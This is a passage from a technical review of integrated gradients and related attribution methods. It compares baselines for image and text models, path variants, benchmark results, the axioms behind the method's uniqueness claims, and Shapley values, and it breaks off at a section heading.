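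Sturmfels and colleagues tested the baselines on 1,000 images that Google's Inception V4 classifier had labelled correctly. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels with average values or blurred ones and recorded how fast the correct class's logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also blurred the pixels, which suggests that a test favours a baseline that removes information in a similar way. When they instead removed a box around the centre of each attribution, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores. The object is usually near the middle of the picture, so a box centred on random scores often covers it too.

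Choosing the baseline whose maps look best would be unsafe. Sturmfels and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the digit, then trained a network that used this corner. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, but a simple edge detector, which ignores the network, outlined the digit and so looked more convincing. However, *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often gives too much importance to irrelevant background.

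### Baselines for text

For text models, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every token has a zero embedding. Unlike a black image, which could be a photograph, this baseline doesn't correspond to any possible sentence. They argue that training gives unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero vector represents a word with no importance. In their translation system, they set every token's embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers.

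This argument is about length, and a transformer's layer normalisation discards the length of a vector, so it is weaker for BERT.

The most common alternative is the padding token, which is added to short texts so that all inputs in a batch have the same length. The model normally ignores padding, so its embedding gets no useful training. Enguehard objects that an untrained vector, or a vector of zeros, could happen to lie close to some words and far from others. A word near the baseline would then score low for the same reason that black pixels do.

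Enguehard prefers the mask token as the baseline. BERT learned during pretraining to treat it as a gap that any word might fill, so a row of mask tokens is a familiar way of withholding words. This argument doesn't apply to models without a mask token, such as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that generates text from left to right. Enguehard uses padding for GPT-2 instead. Fine-tuning could also change how a classifier responds to mask tokens, since the fine-tuning examples normally contain none.

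The unknown token stands for text that the vocabulary can't represent. Like the mask token, it fills a position without revealing a word. But BERT can split almost any English word into known pieces, so the unknown token rarely appears and its embedding has had little training. The token may also carry information, because text that produces it tends to contain unusual symbols.

### Points between words

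Whatever the baseline, a straight line to a word's embedding passes through vectors that belong to no word and that the model never received in training. Unlike a dimmed photograph, these vectors aren't recognisable as weaker versions of the input. Sanyal and Ren (2021) argue in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* that the gradients at such points may be a poor guide to how the model handles text.

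Discretized IG bends the path to keep it near the embeddings of real words. It starts at the word's embedding and picks one of the nearest words in the vocabulary as an anchor. It then adjusts any of the anchor's coordinates that do not lie between those of the current word and the baseline, so that every coordinate moves in only one direction along the path. The adjusted vector becomes the next point on the path, and the search continues from the anchor. One version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment, and another picks the neighbour with the most coordinates already in range.

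Sanyal and Ren measured how far the points on each path lay from the nearest word. For BERT on SST2, the average distance fell from 0.302 with IG to 0.249 or 0.173 with Discretized IG, depending on the version. With padding as the baseline, Discretized IG did better than the other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The models were BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version) and RoBERTa (a retrained version). The datasets were SST2, IMDB (longer film reviews) and Rotten Tomatoes (short reviews).

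It is less clear that closeness to words caused the improvement. One test, log-odds, measures the change in the predicted class's log probability when padding replaces the top-scored words, and lower is better. For DistilBERT on IMDB, IG scored −0.446 and the best version of Discretized IG scored −0.878, but choosing each anchor at random from the whole vocabulary gave −0.834. Across the nine combinations, the correlation between log-odds and distance from words ranged from 1.00 to −0.68.

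The bent path also makes the integral harder to compute. Adding steps brings IG's sum closer to the change in output, but in Discretized IG the extra steps change and lengthen the path, and the error grew. Sanyal and Ren instead inserted midpoints between neighbouring stops. Three rounds of this cut the error from 4.9 to 1.9 per cent, though the log-odds got slightly worse.

Enguehard raises a different objection, that IG moves all the words at once. Halfway along the path, every word's embedding is midway between its baseline and its actual value, which may change the meaning of the sentence. Enguehard's Sequential IG moves one word at a time. To score "funny" in "a warm and funny film", it replaces only "funny" with the mask token and integrates from there to the full sentence. It then repeats this for every other word and rescales the scores.

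Enguehard tested all three methods with both baselines. These are the comprehensiveness scores on SST2, where higher is better:

| Method and baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, padding | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| IG, mask | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| Discretized IG, padding | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
| Discretized IG, mask | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| Sequential IG, padding | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
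| Sequential IG, mask | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

Changing IG's baseline from the padding token to the mask token helped more than replacing its straight path with a nonlinear one. With the mask baseline, ordinary IG had higher comprehensiveness than Discretized IG in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Enguehard concludes that the gaps between word embeddings may matter less than Sanyal and Ren supposed.

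Enguehard's log-odds results are harder to compare across baselines. Gradient times input uses no baseline, yet its log-odds for BERT on SST2 is −0.263 in the mask results and −0.454 in the padding results. The test seems to have changed with the baseline, probably because a different token replaced the removed words. Gradient times input has a comprehensiveness of 0.092 in both sets, so that measure gives a fairer comparison.

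Sequential IG had higher comprehensiveness than IG in seven of the nine combinations with the mask baseline. There is a simple reason to expect this. Only one word moves on each path, so by completeness the scores of that word's embedding numbers sum to

$$F(\text{full sentence}) - F(\text{sentence with that word masked})$$

Before rescaling, the word's score therefore equals the drop in output from masking it. Comprehensiveness also measures the effect of removing words, so the method and the test are very similar.

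The identity also makes the integral unnecessary for word-level attributions. An average SST2 sentence has about 25 words, so Sequential IG with 50 steps needs about 1,250 gradient computations. Running the model once on the full sentence and once with each word masked gives the same ranking from 26 runs, with no gradients or integration error. This would save considerable time, since Enguehard reports that explaining 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days for BERT on one graphics processor.

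Sequential IG also has the same weakness as deleting features one at a time. When either of two words is enough for a positive prediction, both score zero. IG starts with both words missing, so its scores must include the rise in output. Enguehard acknowledges that Sequential IG's scores, summed over the sentence, don't generally equal the change in output.

### Flat stretches of the path

IG was meant to overcome saturation, but a saturated stretch of the path can still distort its scores. In the experiment with brightened photographs, the Inception network's output levelled off at about a fifth of full brightness for most images. Most of the gradients that IG averages therefore come from the remaining four fifths of the path, where the output hardly changes.

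On a flat stretch the scores must sum to zero, by the same proof as before, but they needn't all be zero. Suppose two pixels each travel a distance of 1, and the output rises from 0 to 1 over the first fifth of the path, with each pixel contributing 0.5. On the rest of the path their slopes are 3 and −3, so their effects cancel and the output stays flat, but their scores change by 2.4 and −2.4. The final scores of 2.9 and −1.9 still sum to 1, but the flat stretch has made the second pixel look like strong evidence against the class. Miglani and others (2020) found that gradients from saturated stretches contributed disproportionately to IG's scores on ImageNet classifiers.

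One remedy is to give more weight to gradients from the part of the path where the output changes, as Integrated Decision Gradients does (Walker and others, 2024). A related method, IDGI, divides the change in output over each step among the pixels in proportion to their squared slopes, so a step on which the output doesn't change adds nothing. In the example, both pixels would keep their 0.5.

The discarded gradients may not be noise. Slopes of 3 and −3 mean that the network's output would change if one of the two pixels changed alone, but the straight-line path never changes one without the other.

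Guided IG, by Kapishnikov and others (2021), changes the path by moving the pixels with the smallest slopes first, recomputing the slopes as it goes. A pixel's score is its slope times its movement, so moving it while its slope is small reduces accidental contributions. The endpoints stay the same, and the scores still sum to the change in output.

The disadvantage of always moving the feature with the smaller slope is that a tiny difference in slopes can decide which feature gets the credit. Take $F = x_1 x_2 + 0.1x_2$ from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At the start, the slope is 0 for $x_1$ and 0.1 for $x_2$, so the path takes $x_1$ all the way to 1 first. This gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ the entire 1.1. IG gives them 0.5 and 0.6, which better reflects that the product depends on both features.

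### Geodesics and other recent paths

Several newer methods replace the straight line with a geodesic, the shortest path under some chosen measure of distance. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) propose Geodesic IG, which derives the distance from the network's own gradients, so that a path is longer if it passes through regions where the gradients are large. This measure doesn't determine a unique shortest path. For a network with one output, the length of a path is the total amount by which the output rises and falls along it, so all paths on which the output only rises are equally short. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that the measure is degenerate, and for images they use an approximation that stays near the straight line while avoiding large gradients.

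They also propose a new axiom that the absolute values of the scores must sum to the absolute change in output. This would rule out large positive and negative scores that cancel. Their paper states a theorem that a path satisfies the axiom exactly when it is a geodesic. The function $F = x_1 - x_2$ is a counterexample. Its slopes are 1 and −1 everywhere, so for a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 1), every path gives the scores 2 and −1. Their absolute values sum to 3, but the output changes by 1, so no path satisfies the axiom. The negative score is appropriate here because $x_2$ lowers the output.

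Salek and Enguehard tested Geodesic IG on 100 photographs from the Pascal VOC collection. It reached a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.21 for IG and 0.20 for Guided IG, but they give no confidence intervals. Geodesic IG took about 14 minutes per image, compared with one second for IG. They didn't test the method on text.

Manifold IG, by Zaher and others (2024), derives its distances from the data. It requires training a separate generative model to learn what realistic images look like, and the path stays among such images. According to Salek and Enguehard, its tests on photographs of pets and flowers showed cleaner maps that were harder to manipulate. But the classifier must be retrained on the generative model's reconstructed images, so the method doesn't explain the original classifier. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends shortest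 paths to graph data, where there are no straight lines and two points can have several shortest paths between them.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) starts from the photograph and alters it step by step until the network's prediction approaches equal probabilities for all classes, so no baseline image has to be chosen. The square roots of the class probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1, because their squares sum to 1. The method aims to move the predictions along a geodesic, the shortest arc on that sphere. Extra terms limit the size of each change and keep it smooth across the image.

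A black pixel can receive a nonzero score on such a path, because the procedure may lighten it. However, the scores sum to the difference between the logit for the photograph and the logit for the image the procedure reaches, even if the model's prediction for that image is far from uniform. Instead of choosing a baseline, the user has to choose step sizes and smoothness terms, and the smoothness terms have no obvious equivalent for text.

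Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six ImageNet classifiers. One test measured how well the sizes of the scores match the changes in the network's confidence as pixels return to a blurred image, and FRInGe had the best average on five of the six classifiers. It didn't lead on the more common insertion test, which measures how quickly confidence rises as the top-scored pixels return, or on the deletion test, which measures how quickly confidence falls as they are removed. Blur IG, whose path gradually sharpens a blurred copy of the photograph, did best of the ten other methods on both the insertion and deletion tests. On ResNet-18, the insertion scores were 0.563 for Blur IG, 0.492 for FRInGe and 0.415 for IG. Martino and Tschiatschek suspect that Blur IG benefited because their tests also used blurring.

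*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026) partly supports that suspicion. It compares IG variants on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50 and two image transformers, ViT-Base and CLIP's image encoder. Each cell gives the insertion score (higher is better), followed by the deletion score (lower is better).

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
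| IG | 0.320 / 0.055 | 0.404 / 0.143 | 0.298 / 0.068 |
| Guided IG | 0.279 / 0.038 | 0.390 / 0.068 | 0.307 / 0.065 |
| Blur IG | 0.259 / 0.049 | 0.349 / 0.100 | 0.268 / 0.066 |
| IG with IDGI | 0.377 / 0.063 | 0.406 / 0.111 | 0.295 / 0.062 |
| Random directions | 0.149 / 0.082 | 0.240 / 0.169 | 0.165 / 0.106 |

Blur IG did worse than IG on insertion for all three networks but better on deletion. Guided IG had the best deletion scores on ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, but lower insertion scores than IG on both. Integrating in random directions did worst in every column, so the direction of the path matters. None of the deliberately chosen paths did best in every column. Insertion scores for a single method had a standard deviation of about 0.2 across photographs, far more than the average differences between these paths.

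## The axioms and whether they single out integrated gradients

Image tests do not clearly favour any one path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line based on axioms, their term for properties that an attribution method ought to have. They argued that IG is the only method of its kind that satisfies all of their axioms. Other researchers later showed that this argument fails as stated. Further axioms can repair it, but some are harder to defend than the originals.

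In this table, $A_i(F)$ is the score of feature $i$ for the network $F$, with the input $x$ and the baseline $x'$ held fixed.

| Axiom | Requirement | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity(a) | If only one feature differs from the baseline and the output changes, that feature gets a non-zero score | If $x_j = x'_j$ for all $j \neq i$ and $F(x) \neq F(x')$, then $A_i(F) \neq 0$ | $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1)$ rises from 0 to 1 between $x_1 = 0$ and $x_1 = 2$, so $x_1$ can't score 0 |
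| Sensitivity(b), or dummy | A feature that never affects the output scores zero | If $\partial F/\partial x_i = 0$ everywhere, then $A_i(F) = 0$ | In $F(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1$, $x_2$ scores 0 |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same scores | If $F(x) = G(x)$ for every $x$, then $A_i(F) = A_i(G)$ | $x_1$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_1) - \text{ReLU}(-x_1)$ get the same scores |
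| Completeness | The scores sum to the change in output | $\sum_i A_i(F) = F(x) - F(x')$ | For $x_1x_2$ from (0, 0) to (3, 4), the scores sum to 12 |
| Linearity | A weighted sum of networks gets the same weighted sum of scores | $A_i(aF + bG) = aA_i(F) + bA_i(G)$ | If a model averages two classifiers' logits, each word's score is the average of its two scores |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values and equal baselines score equally | If swapping $x_i$ and $x_j$ never changes $F$, and $x_i = x_j$ and $x'_i = x'_j$, then $A_i(F) = A_j(F)$ | For the sigmoid of $x_1 + x_2$ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features score the same |

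Sundararajan and colleagues treat completeness as stronger than Sensitivity(a), because when only one feature changes, that feature must account for the whole change in output. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this follows only if unchanged features score zero, as they do in IG. For example, a method that always assigns the entire change to the first feature is complete, but it violates Sensitivity(a) when only the second feature differs from the baseline.

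### Methods that break an axiom

Gradient saliency and gradient times input break Sensitivity(a) when the output saturates, as it does in the table's first example.

Guided backpropagation can break Sensitivity(a) even when the gradient is not zero. This method, by Springenberg and others (2014), works like ordinary backpropagation but discards any negative signal that reaches a ReLU on the way back. Sundararajan and colleagues apply it to the network

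$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

With $x_1$ fixed at 3, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. The signal that reaches $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ is −1, so guided backpropagation discards it and gives $x_2$ a score of 0.

DeepLIFT breaks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues compare $f$ with a second network:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

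Both networks output 0 whenever $x_1$ is below 1, and otherwise $\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1$ equals $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$, so they compute the same function. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. In $f$, the value entering the last ReLU rises from −1 to 1. DeepLIFT divides the rise in output by this rise of 2, which gives a slope of one half and scores of 1.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$. In $g$, the value entering the last ReLU rises from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1 and the scores are 2 and −1. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

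Derivatives avoid this problem because the chain rule gives the same slope from input to output whatever the network computes in between. DeepLIFT replaces derivatives with differences between two distant points, which don't combine as reliably. The 2017 paper illustrates the failure with a formula in one variable, but in that case the intermediate terms cancel and the differences combine correctly. The failure arises with several inputs, when the slope at a unit depends on how the network groups them and where its constants appear.

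Sundararajan and colleagues report the same failure for LRP, but whether it occurs depends on the version of LRP. The ε-LRP that Ancona and colleagues analysed equals gradient times input on ReLU networks, so it gives the same scores, 3 and −1, for both $f$ and $g$. It breaks completeness instead, because those scores sum to 2 while the output rises by only 1.

### From cost sharing to the straight line

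IG has a precursor in economics, a method for dividing a shared cost that grew out of a theory Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Suppose two towns share a water supply, and supplying them with $x_1$ and $x_2$ units costs $(x_1 + x_2)^3$. If they want 1 unit and 3 units, the total cost is 64. In the Aumann-Shapley method, both demands grow from zero in proportion, and each town pays the average marginal cost along the way for each unit it wants. When the demands have reached a fraction $\alpha$ of their final size, the marginal cost of a unit is $3(4\alpha)^2 = 48\alpha^2$, which averages 16 as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The towns therefore pay 16 and 48. IG with a baseline of zero uses the same calculation.

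To show that the axioms single out IG, Sundararajan and colleagues used a theorem about cost sharing that Eric Friedman proved in 2004. They took it to imply that the only attribution methods satisfying implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness are path methods, which integrate the gradient along some path from baseline to input. They then argued that the straight line, which IG uses, is the only path that preserves symmetry.

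Linearity and dummy together explain why a feature's score depends on gradients. Suppose two functions $F$ and $G$ have the same partial derivative with respect to $x_i$ everywhere. Then $F - G$ doesn't depend on $x_i$, so by dummy the score of $x_i$ for $F - G$ is zero, and by linearity $x_i$ has the same score for $F$ and $G$. Lundstrom and colleagues conclude that, with the input and baseline fixed, a feature's score can depend only on the function's partial derivative with respect to that feature.

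Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate the symmetry step with $F = x_1x_2$ and paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The score of $x_1$ is the area under the path, and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. Along the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$, the scores are 1/3 and 2/3, although the two features play the same role in $F$. This function doesn't rule out every path that leaves the diagonal, because a path that crosses it can still give the two features equal scores. The general proof therefore uses a symmetric function that changes only on a stretch where the path stays on one side of the diagonal.

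### Why the uniqueness claim is false

Friedman's theorem assumes a cost function that starts at zero, varies smoothly and never falls when someone demands more. It also assumes that nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom and colleagues observe that neural networks don't meet these conditions. A word can lower a logit, so scores must be allowed to be negative.

Once negative scores are allowed, paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues take $F = x_1x_2$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0), and follow a path through (0, 1) and (1, 1):

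1. $x_2$ rises to 1 while $x_1$ is 0. The slope along $x_2$ is 0, so neither score changes.
2. $x_1$ rises to 1 while $x_2$ is 1. The slope along $x_1$ is 1, so $x_1$ gains 1.
3. $x_2$ falls back to 0 while $x_1$ is 1. The slope along $x_2$ is 1, so $x_2$ loses 1.

The final scores of 1 and −1 sum to zero, as completeness requires, because the output is 0 at both ends of the path. But $x_2$ has the same value in the baseline and the input, and raising either feature never lowers the output, so a negative score for $x_2$ makes no sense. Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction. Any such path gives both features a score of 0 here.

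Longer detours can produce scores of any size. Lundstrom and colleagues let the path circle the edge of the unit square $n$ times before going straight from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which gives scores of $0.5 + n$ and $0.5 - n$. Ten circuits give 10.5 and −9.5, which still sum to 1. Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is at least some average over paths.

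The symmetry step has a gap too. Lerma and Lucas point out that the axiom applies only when two features have equal input values and equal baseline values, so a path may curve in all other cases. For example, let feature $i$ move as

$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{\,1 + |x_i|}$$

Features with equal values move together, so they get equal scores whenever the network treats them alike, and symmetry holds. But the path from (0, 0) to (1, 3) is the curve $(t^2, 3t^4)$. For $F = x_1x_2$ it gives scores of 1 and 2, while IG gives 1.5 and 1.5. Lerma and Lucas's own counterexample is also artificial, and they see no reason to abandon the straight line. They object only to the claim that symmetry makes it unique.

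The axioms also don't single out integrated gradients if averages of paths are allowed, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017. If several methods satisfy the axioms, so does their average. Shapley values average over many paths and satisfy all six axioms in the table.

### Repairing the argument

Lundstrom and colleagues rule out non-monotone paths with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature have a negative score if the output never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. They prove that, for smooth functions, the methods satisfying this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly those that average attributions over monotone paths.

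Their proof turns the attribution problem back into a cost-sharing problem. They shift and reflect the features so that the baseline is zero and every feature increases towards its input value. They then add a linear function steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing, apply Friedman's theorem to the sum, and subtract the linear function's scores, which the axioms determine. The result extends to ReLU networks if the paths don't run along a bend, where the gradient is undefined. This condition can fail for IG. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no gradient anywhere on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so IG is undefined for that baseline and input.

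That still leaves many methods that average over monotone paths. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025; first circulated in 2023) proves four results, each showing that only IG satisfies a particular set of axioms.

| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only IG |
|---|---|
| Single monotone paths | Symmetry and affine scale invariance |
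| All methods that use a baseline | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality |
| All methods that use a baseline | Linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity, plus non-decreasing positivity for ReLU networks |
| All methods that use a baseline, on smooth (analytic) functions | A fixed rule for products of powers, and continuity |

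Affine scale invariance requires the scores to stay the same when a feature's units change, for example when both the model and the data are converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius. For a path method, this means the path must have the same shape for every input and baseline, apart from stretching. Symmetry already requires the path from $(0, \ldots, 0)$ to $(1, \ldots, 1)$ to be straight, so every path must be straight. The curved path above breaks affine scale invariance because its exponents change with the units.

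This is the easiest of the four results to accept, but it covers only single paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify that restriction on the grounds that a single path takes less computation, which doesn't affect whether it explains the model better than an average over paths.

The other three results exclude averages by adding stronger axioms. Proportionality requires each score to be proportional to the feature's value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. The water charges of 16 and 48 satisfy it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining networks.

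Under symmetric monotonicity, if one feature's slope is never greater than another's anywhere between the baseline and the input, its score per unit of movement can't be greater either. In the water example, the two towns' slopes are always equal, so the charges per unit must be equal under this axiom too.

The fourth result takes as an axiom that credit for a product is divided among its features in proportion to their exponents, and extends this rule to other functions by continuity. IG follows the rule. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, with a baseline of zero and both features at 2, it gives $x_1$ 100/101 of the output $2^{101}$, because $x_1$ appears 100 times in the product and $x_2$ once. Someone who doubts IG's answer for products has no reason to accept the axiom.

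### Integrated gradients or Shapley values

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, use the name Baseline Shapley for the version of the Shapley value closest to IG. It starts with every feature at its baseline value and switches them to their input values one at a time. Each feature's score is the change in output when it switches, averaged over all possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues compare this with IG on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3).

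On the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller feature, so the output depends only on $x_1$, and IG gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can be switched from 0. In either order, the first switch changes nothing because the other feature is still 0, and the second raises the output to 1, so each feature gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

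IG's attribution is useful to someone who wants to know which feature limits the output, since raising $x_1$ slightly would raise the output and changing $x_2$ slightly would do nothing. The Shapley attribution suits someone who wants to know which features the output needs. Resetting either feature to zero would reduce the output to zero, but IG does not show that $x_2$ is needed.

More examples bring out other differences. All of them have a baseline of zero.

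| Function and input | IG | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (2.9, 3) | 2.9 and 0 | 1.45 and 1.45 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (3.1, 3) | 0 and 3 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (1, 3) | 16 and 48 | 19 and 45 |
| $x_1^3x_2$ at (2, 2) | 12 and 4 | 8 and 8 |

In the first two rows, a small increase in $x_1$ moves all of IG's credit to $x_2$. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that such jumps can't happen when the gradient changes smoothly, but ReLU and max operations remove that guarantee. The rows also show that IG violates demand monotonicity, which requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it doesn't lower the feature's score. Someone using IG to explain a credit model might find that a higher income improved the prediction while income's score fell to zero. Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity but not proportionality. *Unified Shapley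 Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) notes that both methods satisfy dummy, linearity, affine scale invariance and symmetry.

The third row is an argument for IG. Suppose someone records the larger town's demand as three districts of 1 unit each. Baseline Shapley then charges each of the four users 16, so the districts pay 48 in total, whereas the town paid 45 as a single user. Under IG, the total is 48 either way. This matters for images because the number of pixels depends on the resolution. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) describes proportionality as desirable in computer vision.

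The last row is an argument for Shapley values. If the first feature were stored as its cube, $u = x_1^3$, the function would be $ux_2$ and IG would give 8 and 8 instead of 12 and 4. Baseline Shapley gives 8 and 8 under both encodings because it uses only each feature's input and baseline values. IG's scores also depend on how a feature is scaled between those two values, and for a word embedding that scale has no obvious meaning.

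The two methods also feed the network different unfamiliar inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that mixtures of input and baseline, such as a photograph with some pixels blacked out, could distort Shapley values. However, a sentence with some words masked is much closer to BERT's pretraining data than the blended embeddings that IG uses.

IG takes far less computation than Shapley values. A single order of switching takes one run of the network per feature, so an image of 100 by 100 pixels needs 10,000 runs. That is many times more than IG usually needs in total. For a sentence of 25 words, 100 random orders would take about 2,500 runs, which is slow but feasible, so the case for Shapley values is stronger for short texts than for images. Shapley values also work on models without gradients, such as ensembles of decision trees.

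Choosing Shapley values does not determine a single attribution method, because there are several versions. One represents a missing feature by averaging the output over training examples that share the values of the features still present. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this version can give credit to features the model ignores. In one of their examples, the model computes $y^2$ and the input is $x = 5$, $y = 5$. In the data, $x = 5$ exactly when $y = 5$, so knowing $x$ reveals $y$, and $x$ gets half the credit. They found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of ten patient features. The other seven also received non-zero scores.

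Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also doubt that a single best method exists, since no cost-sharing method has every desirable property. But there can still be better reasons to prefer one set of axioms over another, depending on what the scores are used for.

### Requirements and conveniences

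Dummy is the axiom with the strongest case for being required. A developer who wants to confirm that a model ignores a person's sex needs to know that an ignored feature will score zero.

Sensitivity(a) is hard to object to, but it is weaker than its name suggests. It applies only when the input and baseline differ in a single feature, which almost never happens when the baseline is a black image or a row of mask tokens. IG satisfies it and still gives $x_2$ a score of 0 in $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), even though resetting $x_2$ alone would change the output. Symmetry is also weak. Few pairs of inputs to a trained network are exactly interchangeable, so the axiom is mainly useful in proofs.

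Whether a method should satisfy implementation invariance depends on what people want explained. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the axiom by arguing that training can arrive at different weights for the same function, and that scores shouldn't depend on which weights it reaches. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) likewise warns that without the axiom, scores may reflect unimportant features of a model's structure. This is convincing if the aim is to describe how the output depends on the input. But Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the process by which a model reaches its prediction, and two networks can compute the same function by different processes. A method that satisfies the axiom has to give both networks the same explanation, so it can't show how their processes differ, which someone who plans to prune or edit a network may need to know.

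Completeness matters when people use the scores as quantities. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums, where a customer might want to know how much each factor added. Completeness is not necessary for finding the most important words in a review, since doubling every score would leave the ranking unchanged.

Completeness also rules out weak dependence, a property that many readers probably assume. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its input space divides into regions with constant slopes. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) define scores as weakly dependent on the input if they depend only on the linear function that applies around it. The gradient has this property. Complete scores can't have it in general, because their sum has to change when the output changes within a region.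 Srinivas and Fleuret prove that the conflict remains even if completeness only means that the output can be recovered from the scores and the input together, because a linear function of $n$ features has $n$ weights and a constant, which is one number more than a list of $n$ scores can hold.

They illustrate the conflict with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, IG gives these scores:

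| Input | Slopes at the input | IG scores |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 and 1 | 2.5 and 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
| (4, 4) | 3 and 1 | 10 and 6 |

The output responds three times as strongly to $x_1$ as to $x_2$ at all these inputs, but IG ranks $x_2$ higher at the first. The function is 0 everywhere else, so it has jumps that no ReLU network can reproduce, but the same problem occurs without jumps. For $x_2 + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$, the slopes for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2 and 1 at both (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4), while IG gives them scores of 1 and 1.5 at the first point and 6 and 4 at the second. IG correctly divides up the change in output from the baseline, but it is a mistake to use its scores to predict the effect of a small change in the input.

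Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the conflict by scoring the network's biases as well as its inputs. Their full-gradient representation is complete and weakly dependent, but it is no longer a simple list with one score per feature. For $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, it assigns the entire output of 1 to a bias and nothing to $x$. It also violates implementation invariance, because equivalent networks can have their biases in different places.

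Linearity is the hardest axiom to justify as a requirement, although the uniqueness proofs rely on it heavily. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that because an attribution imposes a linear form on the model, it should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has. Linearity is useful for a model that averages several classifiers, but it is less clear why an explanation of a single nonlinear network should satisfy it.

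Linearity also excludes any method that adapts its path to the network. Guided IG is complete, and *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) argues that it preserves symmetry too. For $x_1x_2$ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), Guided IG moves the two features together and gives each a score of 0.5. For $0.1x_2$, it gives 0 and 0.1. Linearity therefore requires scores of 0.5 and 0.6 for $x_1x_2 + 0.1x_2$, but Guided IG gives 0 and 1.1. The geodesic paths of Salek and Enguehard also depend on the network, so they can break linearity too. Guided IG still beat IG on the deletion test in the 2026 benchmark.

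## What complete and linear scores cannot establish

When a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's IG score to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, whatever the function does in between. All three functions in this table are 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1.

| Function | IG score | Slope at the input | Output if $x$ rises to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
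| $x$ | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| $2x - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| $2x - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.75)$ | 1 | −2 | 0.8 |

A small increase in $x$ raises the first output, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. The IG score can't show this difference because it is exactly 1 for all three functions, so computing the integral more accurately wouldn't help. The plain gradient does distinguish them.

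*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) extends this observation to models with many features and to a family of methods that includes IG and SHAP. SHAP is a popular method that computes Shapley values by averaging the model's output over data for the features that are left out.

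### The theorem

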